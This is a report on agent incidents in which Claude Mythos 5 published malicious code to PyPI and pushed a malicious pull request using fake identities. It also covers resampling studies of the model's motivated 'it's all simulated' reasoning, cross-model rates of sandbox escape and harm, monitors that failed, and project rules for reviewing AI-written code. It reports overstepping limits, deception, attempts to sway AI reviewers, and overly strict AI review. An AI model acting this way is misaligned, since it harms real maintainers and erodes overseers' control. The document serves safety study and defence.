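On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thought that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify carrying on, and had recklessly continued its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic considered this the most worrying of the four incidents it had found by then.

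One reason for the change was a test of whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems it was using were real. Anthropic showed each response the model had received from those systems to a separate copy of the model, without any context. The copies judged that 79% of the responses probably came from real systems. During the exercise, the model had clearly said so only three times, after about 1% of its actions.

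These two figures somewhat overstate the bias. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real, while the original model had to raise the question itself and didn't discuss it in 27% of cases. Unlike the copies, the original model had also read the instruction that there was no internet access, which was a fair reason to expect a simulation. But it should have given that reason less weight as the evidence against a simulation grew, and in 72% of cases it described what it saw as part of the simulation.

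Anthropic also paused copies of the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publish the package, the model said they might in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 the share had fallen to about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the package more than a thousand actions later.

The model acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not see (27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise). When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

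### What resampling showed

Questions like these still rely on the model's self-reports. To see what affected its actions, Anthropic used resampling, rerunning the model from a chosen point in the record, often after editing the evidence. For example, researchers could cut the record off just before the model commits to publishing the package, add a sign that the registry is real, and let the model continue many times. They would then compare how often it publishes with how often it does so from the unedited record. If the sign affects whether the model publishes, the two rates should differ.

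| Change to the record | What Mythos 5 did in the reruns |
|---|---|
| Signs that the internet was real, added just before it committed to its plan | Said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but still acted outside the exercise in about 45%, roughly as often as without the signs |
| A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
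| A reminder to stay within the task's limits, placed immediately before its next action | Stopped in 90% of reruns |
| The same reminder, placed three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of reruns |

The first result is hard to reconcile with the July explanation. If Mythos 5 had gone ahead only because it believed it was in a simulation, it should have gone ahead less often when it doubted that. The added signs changed what it wrote, with no clear effect on whether it went ahead. In one rerun, it noted that the registry looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

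However, the second result shows that the model's beliefs did matter, because it stopped using the real registry once the evidence left no doubt. Together, the two results suggest that the model would not knowingly attack a real system but would take a large risk of attacking one. It could have reduced that risk by checking whether the internet was real. Anthropic found that it never tested this systematically, even though its plan had led it to do things that made little sense in an exercise, such as search for cryptocurrency.

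The same reminder became much less effective after the model had taken a few more steps of its own, which points to another cause. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it also influenced how the model interpreted new evidence. This suggests that giving an agent a rule once, at the start of a long task, may not be enough.

Resampling can also show whether a good decision was typical. In another incident, an internal Anthropic research model broke into a company's system but stopped when it recognised that the company was real. In July, Anthropic took this as a cautiously hopeful sign about its newest models. When Anthropic later reran the model from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original decision may have been lucky.

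These experiments have several weaknesses. The edited record still contains everything the model did before the edit, including its misbehaviour, and the model may simply continue in the same way. In longer reruns, another Claude model simulates responses from the outside world. AI models also graded most of the results, because there were too many for people to read. Anthropic is more confident in the differences between conditions than in the individual percentages, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both sides of a comparison.

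Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity for beliefs that it had not written down. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, one tool found a sign that the model believed the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool sometimes produces false results. Anthropic found no sign that the model had tried to hide its actions or pursue any goal beyond the task.

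The package is an odd case of sabotage because Mythos 5 wrote malicious code on purpose, but the intended target was a fictional company. PyPI, the scanners and the security company had to handle it the same way regardless of intent.

### Why Mythos 5 may have been worse than other models

Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but it found two likely contributors in the model's training. The first is that much of the training takes place in simulated applications and websites, which may teach a model to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. The second is that in about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that nothing was real. Those episodes were in fact simulated, but a model that learns this excuse may also use it when its actions have real effects. Most of these episodes came from a small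 group of tasks, some of which had no working solution because of design mistakes.

The other likely contributor was Anthropic's choice between two versions of the model. Anthropic had trained one of them on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, rewarding the model only if it accepted failure and did not try to get around the obstacle. The company had little evidence that this training helped, and worried that it made the model lazy. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it as Mythos 5.

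Anthropic now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake. It later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and finished training it on a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the copy's reasoning scored an average of 2.8 in simulated tests, compared with 4.1 for the released model. That is a clear improvement, though the test used only 12 scenarios. The improvement suggests that the behaviour isn't an unavoidable result of making models more capable.

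### How often the behaviour recurs

One run cannot show how likely a model is to do something like this again, so Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside its stated limits. The exercise included elements of the PyPI incident and of a separate UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 submitted a malicious pull request. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) examines the pull request incident.

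Anthropic also tested its models on simulated tasks in software engineering, machine learning and data, and system operations. The models could not finish these tasks without probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. The table gives the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other technical work |
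|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The 82% for Mythos 5 covers several kinds of severely harmful action, including planting a malicious package, faking an identity, deceiving a person and breaking into someone else's system, so it is not the chance that the model will publish malware. An AI auditor ran the exercise and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Anthropic does not know how often real users create similar conditions, such as an impossible task with unclear permission.

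The models also correctly identified the exercise as a simulation. In every run where a model did serious harm, its written reasoning treated something about the situation as fake. Mythos 5 usually treated the whole environment as fake, but in 24% of its harmful runs it treated the systems as real and the people as bots or actors. A model that behaves badly only when it correctly detects a simulation would be less dangerous than these rates suggest. But the PyPI incident happened because Mythos 5 mistook a real situation for a simulation, so newer related models could do the same.

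The comparison between models is more useful than the rates, because every model faced the same kind of auditor. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise, but no better than the older Opus 4.6 or 4.7. Mythos 5 therefore looks like an outlier, and the results don't show steady progress from one model to the next. Anthropic warns against using the results to rank its models precisely.

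The newer models also did better in resampling. Anthropic gave each model the original record up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan and let it take one more turn. Opus 5 always held back, Mythos 5.1 did so about 85% of the time, and Mythos 5 about 23%. However, the newer models were reacting to another model's decisions, and one turn is weak evidence of what they would do over a thousand.

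### What the incident means for ordinary coding

The exercise differed from ordinary coding in ways that made an attack more likely. Anthropic had told the model to break into a system and had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, in order to measure what the model could do. The filters on Claude Fable 5, a generally available model, would have stopped the session almost immediately, partly because the instructions described an attack. One of the monitors that Anthropic uses to review records afterwards would probably have missed the incident, because the model's claims that everything was simulated led it to classify the activity as harmless.

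Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks for a cyberattack. That is reasonable for publishing malware, but less so for the underlying recklessness. Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in 59% of runs in the simulated technical work, where nobody had asked for an attack. Anthropic describes it as the model most likely to do so, but by Anthropic's own figures Sonnet 4.6 did so more often. These tasks were impossible to complete within the rules, which is unusual for coding tasks, but a coding agent can easily encounter one when a password is missing or a server is down.

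An agent's access may matter more than its task. Mythos 5 needed most of its session to get the means to publish a package, but an agent in a project's build system may already have them.

Since the incidents, Anthropic has asked outside testers to block internet access by default, check that every challenge has a solution, and monitor the model while it works. It also wants instructions to state limits as rules, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the rule still applies, but the description becomes false and the model may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

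Anthropic ran all the experiments on Mythos 5's motives itself. It has published the 1,022-page record of the session so that others can examine it. It also agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records and employees for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October, is separate from that investigation. It is based only on Anthropic's internal risk report from August and was written without the access that Anthropic promised for the investigation.

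## The malicious pull request in the UK AI Security Institute's test

One week after Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI, another agent running the same model tried to get harmful code into an open-source project through a pull request. The agent was taking part in a hacking exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), but the project was unrelated to it. The agent used false identities to press for approval, much as someone had pressured the maintainer of xz in 2022.

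### The exercise and the attack

Each agent in the exercise had to find a protected piece of data in a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), the institute was comparing a new range with an existing one. It tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and, as in the exercise that led to the PyPI package, switched off the safeguards against hacking.

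In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then concluded that the system it had to break into obtained software from GitHub, and it searched there for a project to attack. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the project as myNetwork. The developer's email address used a domain that also appeared in network records from the exercise, and the agent took this as a link between the developer and the exercise. This was weak evidence, because many unrelated people use the same email provider.

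The agent submitted a pull request with malicious code and posed as several invented people to urge the maintainer to accept it. It also emailed the maintainer and another developer, sometimes with malicious files, and posted instructions meant for the maintainer's AI coding agent. The Hacker News reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI's report describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, and says AISI had never before seen a model target real people this way. The agent used the internet connection AISI had given it and did not break out of its test environment, unlike OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face incident.

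### Who stopped it

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, publicly warned the maintainer that the pull request contained malware. He was not involved in the test. Two accounts controlled by the agent then disputed his warning.

According to SC Media, Demir told Reuters that he did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and that the replies made him begin to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in his own isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then closed the pull request for security reasons.

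Demir's brief doubt shows how the false identities could have worked. Two apparent users of the software disagreed with one stranger, so a maintainer who followed the majority would have sided with the agent. Demir ran the code, which gave him evidence that did not depend on trusting either side.

A GitHub setting may also have helped. It holds a project's automated checks on a first-time contributor's pull request until a maintainer approves them, which keeps a stranger's code from running on the project's servers before anyone has looked at it. Red Sky Alliance credits this pause with giving the reviewer a chance to catch the code. That probably overstates its importance, since the maintainer had to decide whether to merge the change either way.

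AISI discovered the attack separately on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers from a testing system, looked into the agent's activity, and found the pull request. Within about an hour, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It also suspended staff access to four models, including Mythos 5.

AISI's response may not have cut the main attack short. XenoSpectrum reports that the agent kept trying until it used up the tokens allotted to its run. If so, Demir and the maintainer had to withstand the whole attempt on their own, and the response only prevented further ones.

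The malicious code never entered the project, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the people it had contacted. Still, AISI judged in its report that "in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

That seems right for this case. Demir volunteered to review the code, and most pull requests to small projects have no volunteer reviewer. The maintainer might have refused the change even without Demir's review, since it came from an account with no history. But a more capable agent could write code that looks less suspicious, or build up an account history first.

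### What the counts show

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions (actions outside the limits of the test) in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine runs, and AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. The other models took none.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
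| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol looks too large to be chance. If the ten runs had been distributed at random among the two models' 78 runs, there would have been only about a 2% chance of GPT-5.6 Sol having at most one of them.

However, that calculation wrongly treats every run as independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub telling other agents working on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left. Its misbehaviour therefore made theirs easier, and several of the nine runs may have a common origin.

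The runs also differed in difficulty, because AISI used two ranges and gave some agents faulty instructions. Comparing the two percentages would be fair only if both models had faced the same mix of conditions. AISI describes the 19 actions as a count, not a rate, according to Red Sky Alliance, and most of them belonged to one sustained line of activity.

Anthropic later examined the other eight Mythos 5 runs. XenoSpectrum reports that in six, the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password, and that in five, it expected an AI system to review its code and tried to influence the reviewer. The password guessing is hard to reconcile with AISI's August statement that no agent had tried to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's systems, unless AISI counted the computer as part of the exercise.

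### The conditions that allowed it

The agent could not have reached anyone without open internet access. AISI had allowed this access so that agents could download tools, and had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models. It admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI had disclosed its own incident four days before the first unsanctioned action in AISI's test. AISI now requires a specific justification before it gives an agent internet access.

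Disabling the safeguards probably mattered too, because they are meant to block this kind of activity. AISI stresses that the public cannot use the models in this configuration. But some organisations have access to a similar configuration. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited members of a programme for defensive security work, without the safety filters built into its generally available model, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

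The faulty instructions gave some agents a reason to think that they could not succeed within the rules. AISI had given agents on the harder range the instructions for the easier one, and these put a network that the agents needed for the intended solution off limits. In 7 of the 10 Mythos 5 runs with such instructions, the model tried to attack the forbidden network. (This was misbehaviour inside the exercise, so these are not the same ten runs as those in which agents targeted outsiders.)

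An impossible task can't fully explain the behavior, because AISI found that in some runs the agent targeted outsiders even when it had the instructions it needed. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed to be told.

AISI had no system for monitoring the agents' actions in real time. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July. A monitor built for the purpose could have flagged or blocked the attack much earlier. The general alarm had the advantage of responding to network traffic rather than to the model's account of what it was doing. In the PyPI incident, such an account would probably have misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

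The institute is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls. By August, it had searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests, containing almost four million messages, for similar behaviour it might have missed.

These conditions explain how an agent reached a real maintainer, but not why it chose to deceive them. The choice of model matters a great deal, since in AISI's later simulated tests of the same kind of situation, models attacked an outsider in 0% to 60% of runs, depending on the model.

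### What the October analyses agree on

AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the model's behaviour on 23 October. Anthropic called the model's use of false identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Anthropic considered the incident about as serious as the one on PyPI, though the model had strayed slightly less from its task because it tried permitted methods first.

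During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" who were part of the exercise. AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested whether this belief explained the model's actions.

When the record of a long task no longer fits in a model's memory, the model writes a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious pull request and replaced its misleading words, such as "persona", with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. With each version, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the outside world, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of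 the task.

Mythos 5 needed about four clarifications on average before it said, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

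A false belief about the maintainer therefore can't fully explain the attack. A direct order changed the model's behavior much more than facts did, however many it was given. In Anthropic's experiments on the PyPI incident, by contrast, simply telling the model that a server was on the public internet was enough to stop it from uploading its package there.

The experiment is limited because the researchers counted preparations for an attack as continuing it, and because the summary described a plan already well under way. An agent that learned the same facts at the start might behave better. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising the harm early made attacks less likely, but that models almost never stopped an attack once they had begun it.

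Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the experiment with six other models. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people, but Opus 5.5 did not. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

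The researchers also looked at the reasons models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds that were clearly invalid. Mythos 5 gave such reasons more often than any other model. The most common, in 90% of answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for Claude. Others were that the developer's profile mentioned AI coding tools (83%) and that the developer opened pull requests and merged them within about a minute (45%).

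All of these are normal in projects where people work with coding agents. Transformers, for example, has an instruction file for agents. As real developers use AI more, their projects will increasingly have the features that Mythos 5 mistook for signs of a simulation.

Every invalid reason Mythos 5 gave supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. If the model had simply been bad at judging evidence, some of its mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion. It also made more of these mistakes than less capable Anthropic models did. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning, as Anthropic had concluded about the PyPI incident.

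In the University of Surrey's *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions*, the experts Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski object that the term is "the language of intent" and could mislead or alarm people. They were commenting on Anthropic's earlier statement, but the objection applies here too. AISI's evidence shows only that the errors lean in one direction, which does not require the model to want anything. The institute suggests that training may have favoured models whose reasoning leans that way because they complete more tasks.

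Motivated reasoning also doesn't explain every attack. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model didn't justify the harm because it never mentioned that harm was possible.

The agreement between AISI and Anthropic is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately, because they shared unredacted records and discussed their findings. Each also had its own conduct to explain, since AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had trained the model. AISI also used Anthropic's Opus 5 to classify the behaviour of every model, including Opus 5. AISI is giving the records to METR for an independent review.

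### Better training or suspicion of a test

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common the behaviour is. In each, a model worked on a hacking challenge after several failed attempts and could attack an outsider, such as the maintainer of an open-source project. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not go through with an attack.

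| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
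| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

This is a much fairer comparison than the counts from July, because every model faced the same 100 scenarios and no agent could use what another had left behind. It confirms that Mythos 5 is more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack outsiders. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of space for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs.

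Both organisations found that Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI says it can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or only better at recognising when they are being tested.

A model's suspicions about the test could distort the results. As in Anthropic's simulated exercise, a model may attack more often than it would in real life if it thinks GitHub and its users are fake. It may also hold back if it thinks someone is checking whether it behaves well, which would make the measured attack rate too low.

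In 2% of runs, Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility that someone was checking, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers described a test of alignment. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility of being checked much more often. After reading samples of Opus 5.5's reasoning, the researchers think that considering this possibility may partly explain why it did not attack.

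The reasons in the table do not settle the question, because a well-aligned model and a model that suspected someone was grading its conduct would both write that an attack was out of scope or harmful.

Anthropic's retrained copy of Mythos 5 reasoned with less bias, which is separate evidence for the effect of training. But that experiment also used simulations, so it does not rule out the other explanation, and both could be partly true. The difference matters to maintainers because a model that holds back only when it suspects a test could still attack a project that it recognises as real.

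The size of the improvement also depends on the test. Mythos 5.1's 0.3% in AISI's scenarios is one run out of 300. In Anthropic's own simulated exercise, which counted more kinds of harm and allowed no solution within the rules, the same model still did serious harm in a third of runs, though that was also an improvement.

By contrast, the rate rose across OpenAI's models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and published the result in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The comparison is difficult because GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might be more careful on the real internet. AISI points out that the attacks were still outside the task the model had been given.

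Greater ability may partly explain the rise. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, and a more capable model with the same tendencies would overcome more of them. GPT-5.5's score of 0% is therefore not strong evidence that it would refuse to attack if an attack were easy.

AISI recommends that testers take harmful behaviour seriously even when a model says its environment is simulated, because models also say this about real environments. In 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, OpenAI found signs that the model believed its environment was simulated.

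## Reviewing agent-written changes: the PyTorch rules and the evidence

Mythos 5's malicious pull request failed after a student with no role in the project examined it. A large project can't rely on volunteers like him, so it needs rules about who reads a change before a maintainer merges it. PyTorch published its rules for AI-written code as a playbook in May 2026, after a meeting of its compiler developers. PyTorch calls the playbook half descriptive and half prescriptive, because only some of the team already worked this way.

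### A person reads and answers for every line

In PyTorch's main repository, a person must read every line of AI-written code, and whoever submits the code is responsible for it. PyTorch bases these rules on its duty to users to release code that is correct and that its developers can understand and maintain.

Because human review is now the bottleneck, authors are also expected to make their changes easy to review. They should write down what the reviewer needs to know, since an AI-written summary may be complete but isn't tailored to what the reviewer already knows. They should also suggest a reading order for large changes and keep cosmetic edits separate from edits that alter what the program does.

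Authors must answer reviewers' questions themselves. An agent may make the changes a reviewer requests, but the author must read them and confirm that they solve the problem. Reviewers should ask an AI model routine questions first and bring only the unresolved ones to the author.

Edward Yang, a PyTorch developer who writes online as ezyang (2025), thinks the human conversation matters because code review within a team should mainly keep its members in agreement about how the software ought to work. For example, AI models tend to write overly defensive code that tests for situations the rest of the program already rules out. If Yang only wanted such code fixed, he could pass his comments straight to a coding agent.

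A good answer to a review comment is only weak evidence that the author understands the code. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) says his review comments on Apache DataFusion, a program for querying large datasets, often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the agent's replies were good enough to make the student doubt his own correct finding.

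One of Yang's own tools relaxes the reading rule for approved pull requests. *mergedog* (ezyang, 2026) describes a program that takes these pull requests through PyTorch's automated tests. If a test fails, Claude works out whether the change caused the failure and may write a fix, which mergedog adds to the pull request. In one example, Claude judged that seven failures were unrelated to the change, and Yang checked its reasoning and merged the pull request. In another, Claude repaired two files in about four minutes, which saved days of waiting for the original contributor.

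Mergedog lets Claude work only on code and comments that a maintainer has approved, and it stops if an untrusted user adds something later. This protects the project from outsiders. Mergedog ends by posting a summary of Claude's work and waiting for a person to order the merge, but it doesn't require that person to read Claude's fixes first. The playbook, published later the same month, does require a person to read them before the merge.

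### Batches, unreviewed code and owners

Agents can work through a list of known bugs and produce many pull requests at once. Many of these bugs are too minor for a person to spend days on, but fixing them all would be worthwhile. PyTorch asks for general agreement beforehand that a batch of pull requests is worth the reviewers' time. The person who runs the agents must review the results first and improve the agents' work in response to feedback.

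Driss (2026) built a tool that sends agents to remote machines to work on reported problems in PyTorch. Each agent gets its own copy of PyTorch in about 30 seconds, then tries to reproduce the problem, find the cause, fix it and test the fix. By mid-March, maintainers had merged two of the resulting changes, and Driss had closed four old reports because the problems no longer occurred.

The tool never opens a pull request by itself. A person must first write a note explaining what the change does and why it is correct. One of the two merged changes fixed invalid results in part of a model by removing a condition on when PyTorch could use a particular routine. The note helps here because a reviewer can't tell from the deletion alone whether the condition was still needed.

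Six weeks later, Driss called this way of working very useful in practice but "soul sucking". That is a problem for any rule that depends on people reading carefully.

Prior agreement could have spared the Transformers maintainers 39 nearly identical pull requests for a single task. But it works only when contributors ask first, and many people who submit agent-written changes to open-source projects do not ask.

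PyTorch keeps AI-written code that nobody has reviewed out of its main repository. It runs several experiments with such code in separate repositories, under these conditions:

- A named person remains accountable for the code, and PyTorch does not accept it from untrusted sources.
- That person understands the overall design, even without having read every line.
- A boundary designed by people separates the code from the rest of the system, so that developers could throw it away and rewrite it.
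- The code passes an AI review that covers security, tests and the rules that the whole system must obey.

PyTorch would also consider unreviewed code for the main repository if it came with a reviewed program that verifies its results. The LLVM project, which makes compiler tools that parts of PyTorch depend on, already values this kind of evidence. Its AI policy gives the example of a pull request that included a mathematical proof of correctness.

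The boundary limits the damage from honest mistakes, but it would not contain malicious code. A Python package can normally read the same files and keys as the program that loads it, as the torchtriton attack showed. The condition that excludes untrusted sources is more useful against sabotage.

The playbook also proposes giving the owner of each part of PyTorch, the person who best understands how it works, time to object before a change is merged. If the owner doesn't respond by a deadline, normal review is enough, so an absent owner can't block a change. As of May, PyTorch had not worked out the details. The delay would make it harder to rush a harmful change past the person most likely to recognise it, unless that person is the attacker, as in the xz case.

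### Automatic approval of low-risk changes

PyTorch also planned to copy RADAR, a system Meta uses to approve low-risk changes without human review, and has since done so. According to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026), an AI reviewer can now approve pull requests from PyTorch's maintainers. In the playbook, PyTorch had promised to limit these approvals to maintainers who already have approval rights over the files they are changing. It said the aim was to speed up changes that are already easy to review, without lowering the standard for merging.

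*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains why Meta built RADAR. In one year, changes per developer grew by 51% and significant lines per change by 106%. Agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth, and the share of changes reviewed within a day fell.

When a Meta employee submits a change, RADAR checks it in three steps:

1. It checks whether the author and the change are eligible. For example, interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days, and some kinds of code always need a human reviewer.
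2. It searches the change for phrases and files on a list of exclusions.
3. It calculates a risk score, based on how likely the change is to cause a serious failure, and an AI model reads the code. By default, only the 5% of changes with the lowest risk qualify.

If the change passes, the author can merge it immediately and a person reviews it afterwards. If it also meets a stricter set of criteria, nobody has to review it. Changes from automated tools go through a similar process with looser risk limits, and people have some time to reject them before they take effect.

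RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them (62%). Developers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed changes caused serious failures a fiftieth as often.

RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so much of the fifty-fold difference could come from the selection. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause serious failures. At that setting, the flagged changes would cause such failures 13.5 times as often as the rest, before any person or AI model had reviewed them. The paper also says that its comparison does not establish cause.

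The results also come from a different setting. RADAR excludes changes to open-source code, the only kind GreenLight handles. Adams and colleagues combine changes from employees with those from automated tools, while PyTorch planned to cover only maintainers' pull requests. PyTorch has said RADAR's approvals inside Meta are good, but neither that statement nor the paper provides evidence about an open-source project.

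The figures provide very little evidence about sabotage. Developers reverse a change only after they notice something wrong with it, so a well-hidden backdoor would count as a success.

### AI review against a fixed list

Another planned tool was an AI linter, which would check each change against a list of questions, such as whether it adds a feature that outside users will come to depend on, or forces the program to wait while data moves from the graphics processor to the main processor. Each part of PyTorch could have its own list. The tool would help with checks that a person might forget or skip out of boredom, but it was not supposed to replace a human reviewer, so PyTorch avoided the term "AI code review".

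PyTorch now has broader instructions for an AI reviewer, called *pr-review*. The reviewer checks every changed line against a checklist covering security, tests and compatibility with existing programs. It also starts several copies of itself to read the surrounding code. A separate copy checks each problem they report, and the reviewer drops any that turn out to be wrong. It then recommends that the maintainers approve the change, request changes or discuss it further.

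The requirement to read the surrounding code is sensible, since Opus 4.7 needed that code to find the bug that had made Claude Code forgetful. The instructions also forbid the model to recommend approval if it runs out of time to finish the review.

The AI reviewer can be too strict. Yang wrote in *AI Agents* (October 2026) that Claude had been "overly aggressive" as a code reviewer, and he drew up guidance on when it should hold up a change. The difficult cases included problems that existed before the change, faults that might never occur in practice, and faults with little effect. The strictness may come partly from an instruction telling the model that everything worth mentioning must be fixed. False alarms take up maintainers' time, and a human reviewer who sees many of them may start to ignore valid warnings.

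Another planned tool would help contributors whose changes break software inside Meta that they can't see. An agent would write a small public test that passes without the change and fails with it. The test is stronger evidence than an AI reviewer's opinion because anyone can run it. It would also add to the public tests that later changes must pass.

### Rules in other projects

Few popular GitHub projects have rules for AI-written contributions. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) searched 1,000 of the most popular active projects on GitHub and found AI policies in 118. Of these, 60 welcomed AI-assisted contributions, 32 permitted them and 26 discouraged them. Most of the policies (88, or 74%) required a person to be involved, and 60 (51%) required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

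Software projects that machine learning developers use commonly require human involvement in contributions. Keras, a library for building models, holds the human author entirely responsible for a contribution. uv, an installer for Python packages, does not allow autonomous agents to contribute.

LLVM's main rule is similar to PyTorch's, but its policy is stricter about agents. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read everything it produces before asking anyone else to review it, and they must be able to answer questions about it. They must also label contributions that contain a substantial amount of AI-written material. The policy bans agents that act on LLVM's sites without human approval and gives the @claude agent on GitHub as an example. PyTorch encourages its reviewers to use that same agent. LLVM also bans review tools that post comments nobody has checked, which rules out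 GreenLight.

LLVM justifies all this with its "golden rule", under which the project must gain more from a contribution than its reviewers spend on it. The policy also forbids using AI on tasks reserved for beginners, because those tasks exist to teach new contributors.

LLVM suggests that contributors disclose AI assistance with an "Assisted-by" line in the commit message, and the Linux kernel also has a disclosure tag. These tags show reviewers which tool helped with a change and make later research, such as the Vibe Security Radar's, more reliable. Their value depends on how many contributors use them honestly.

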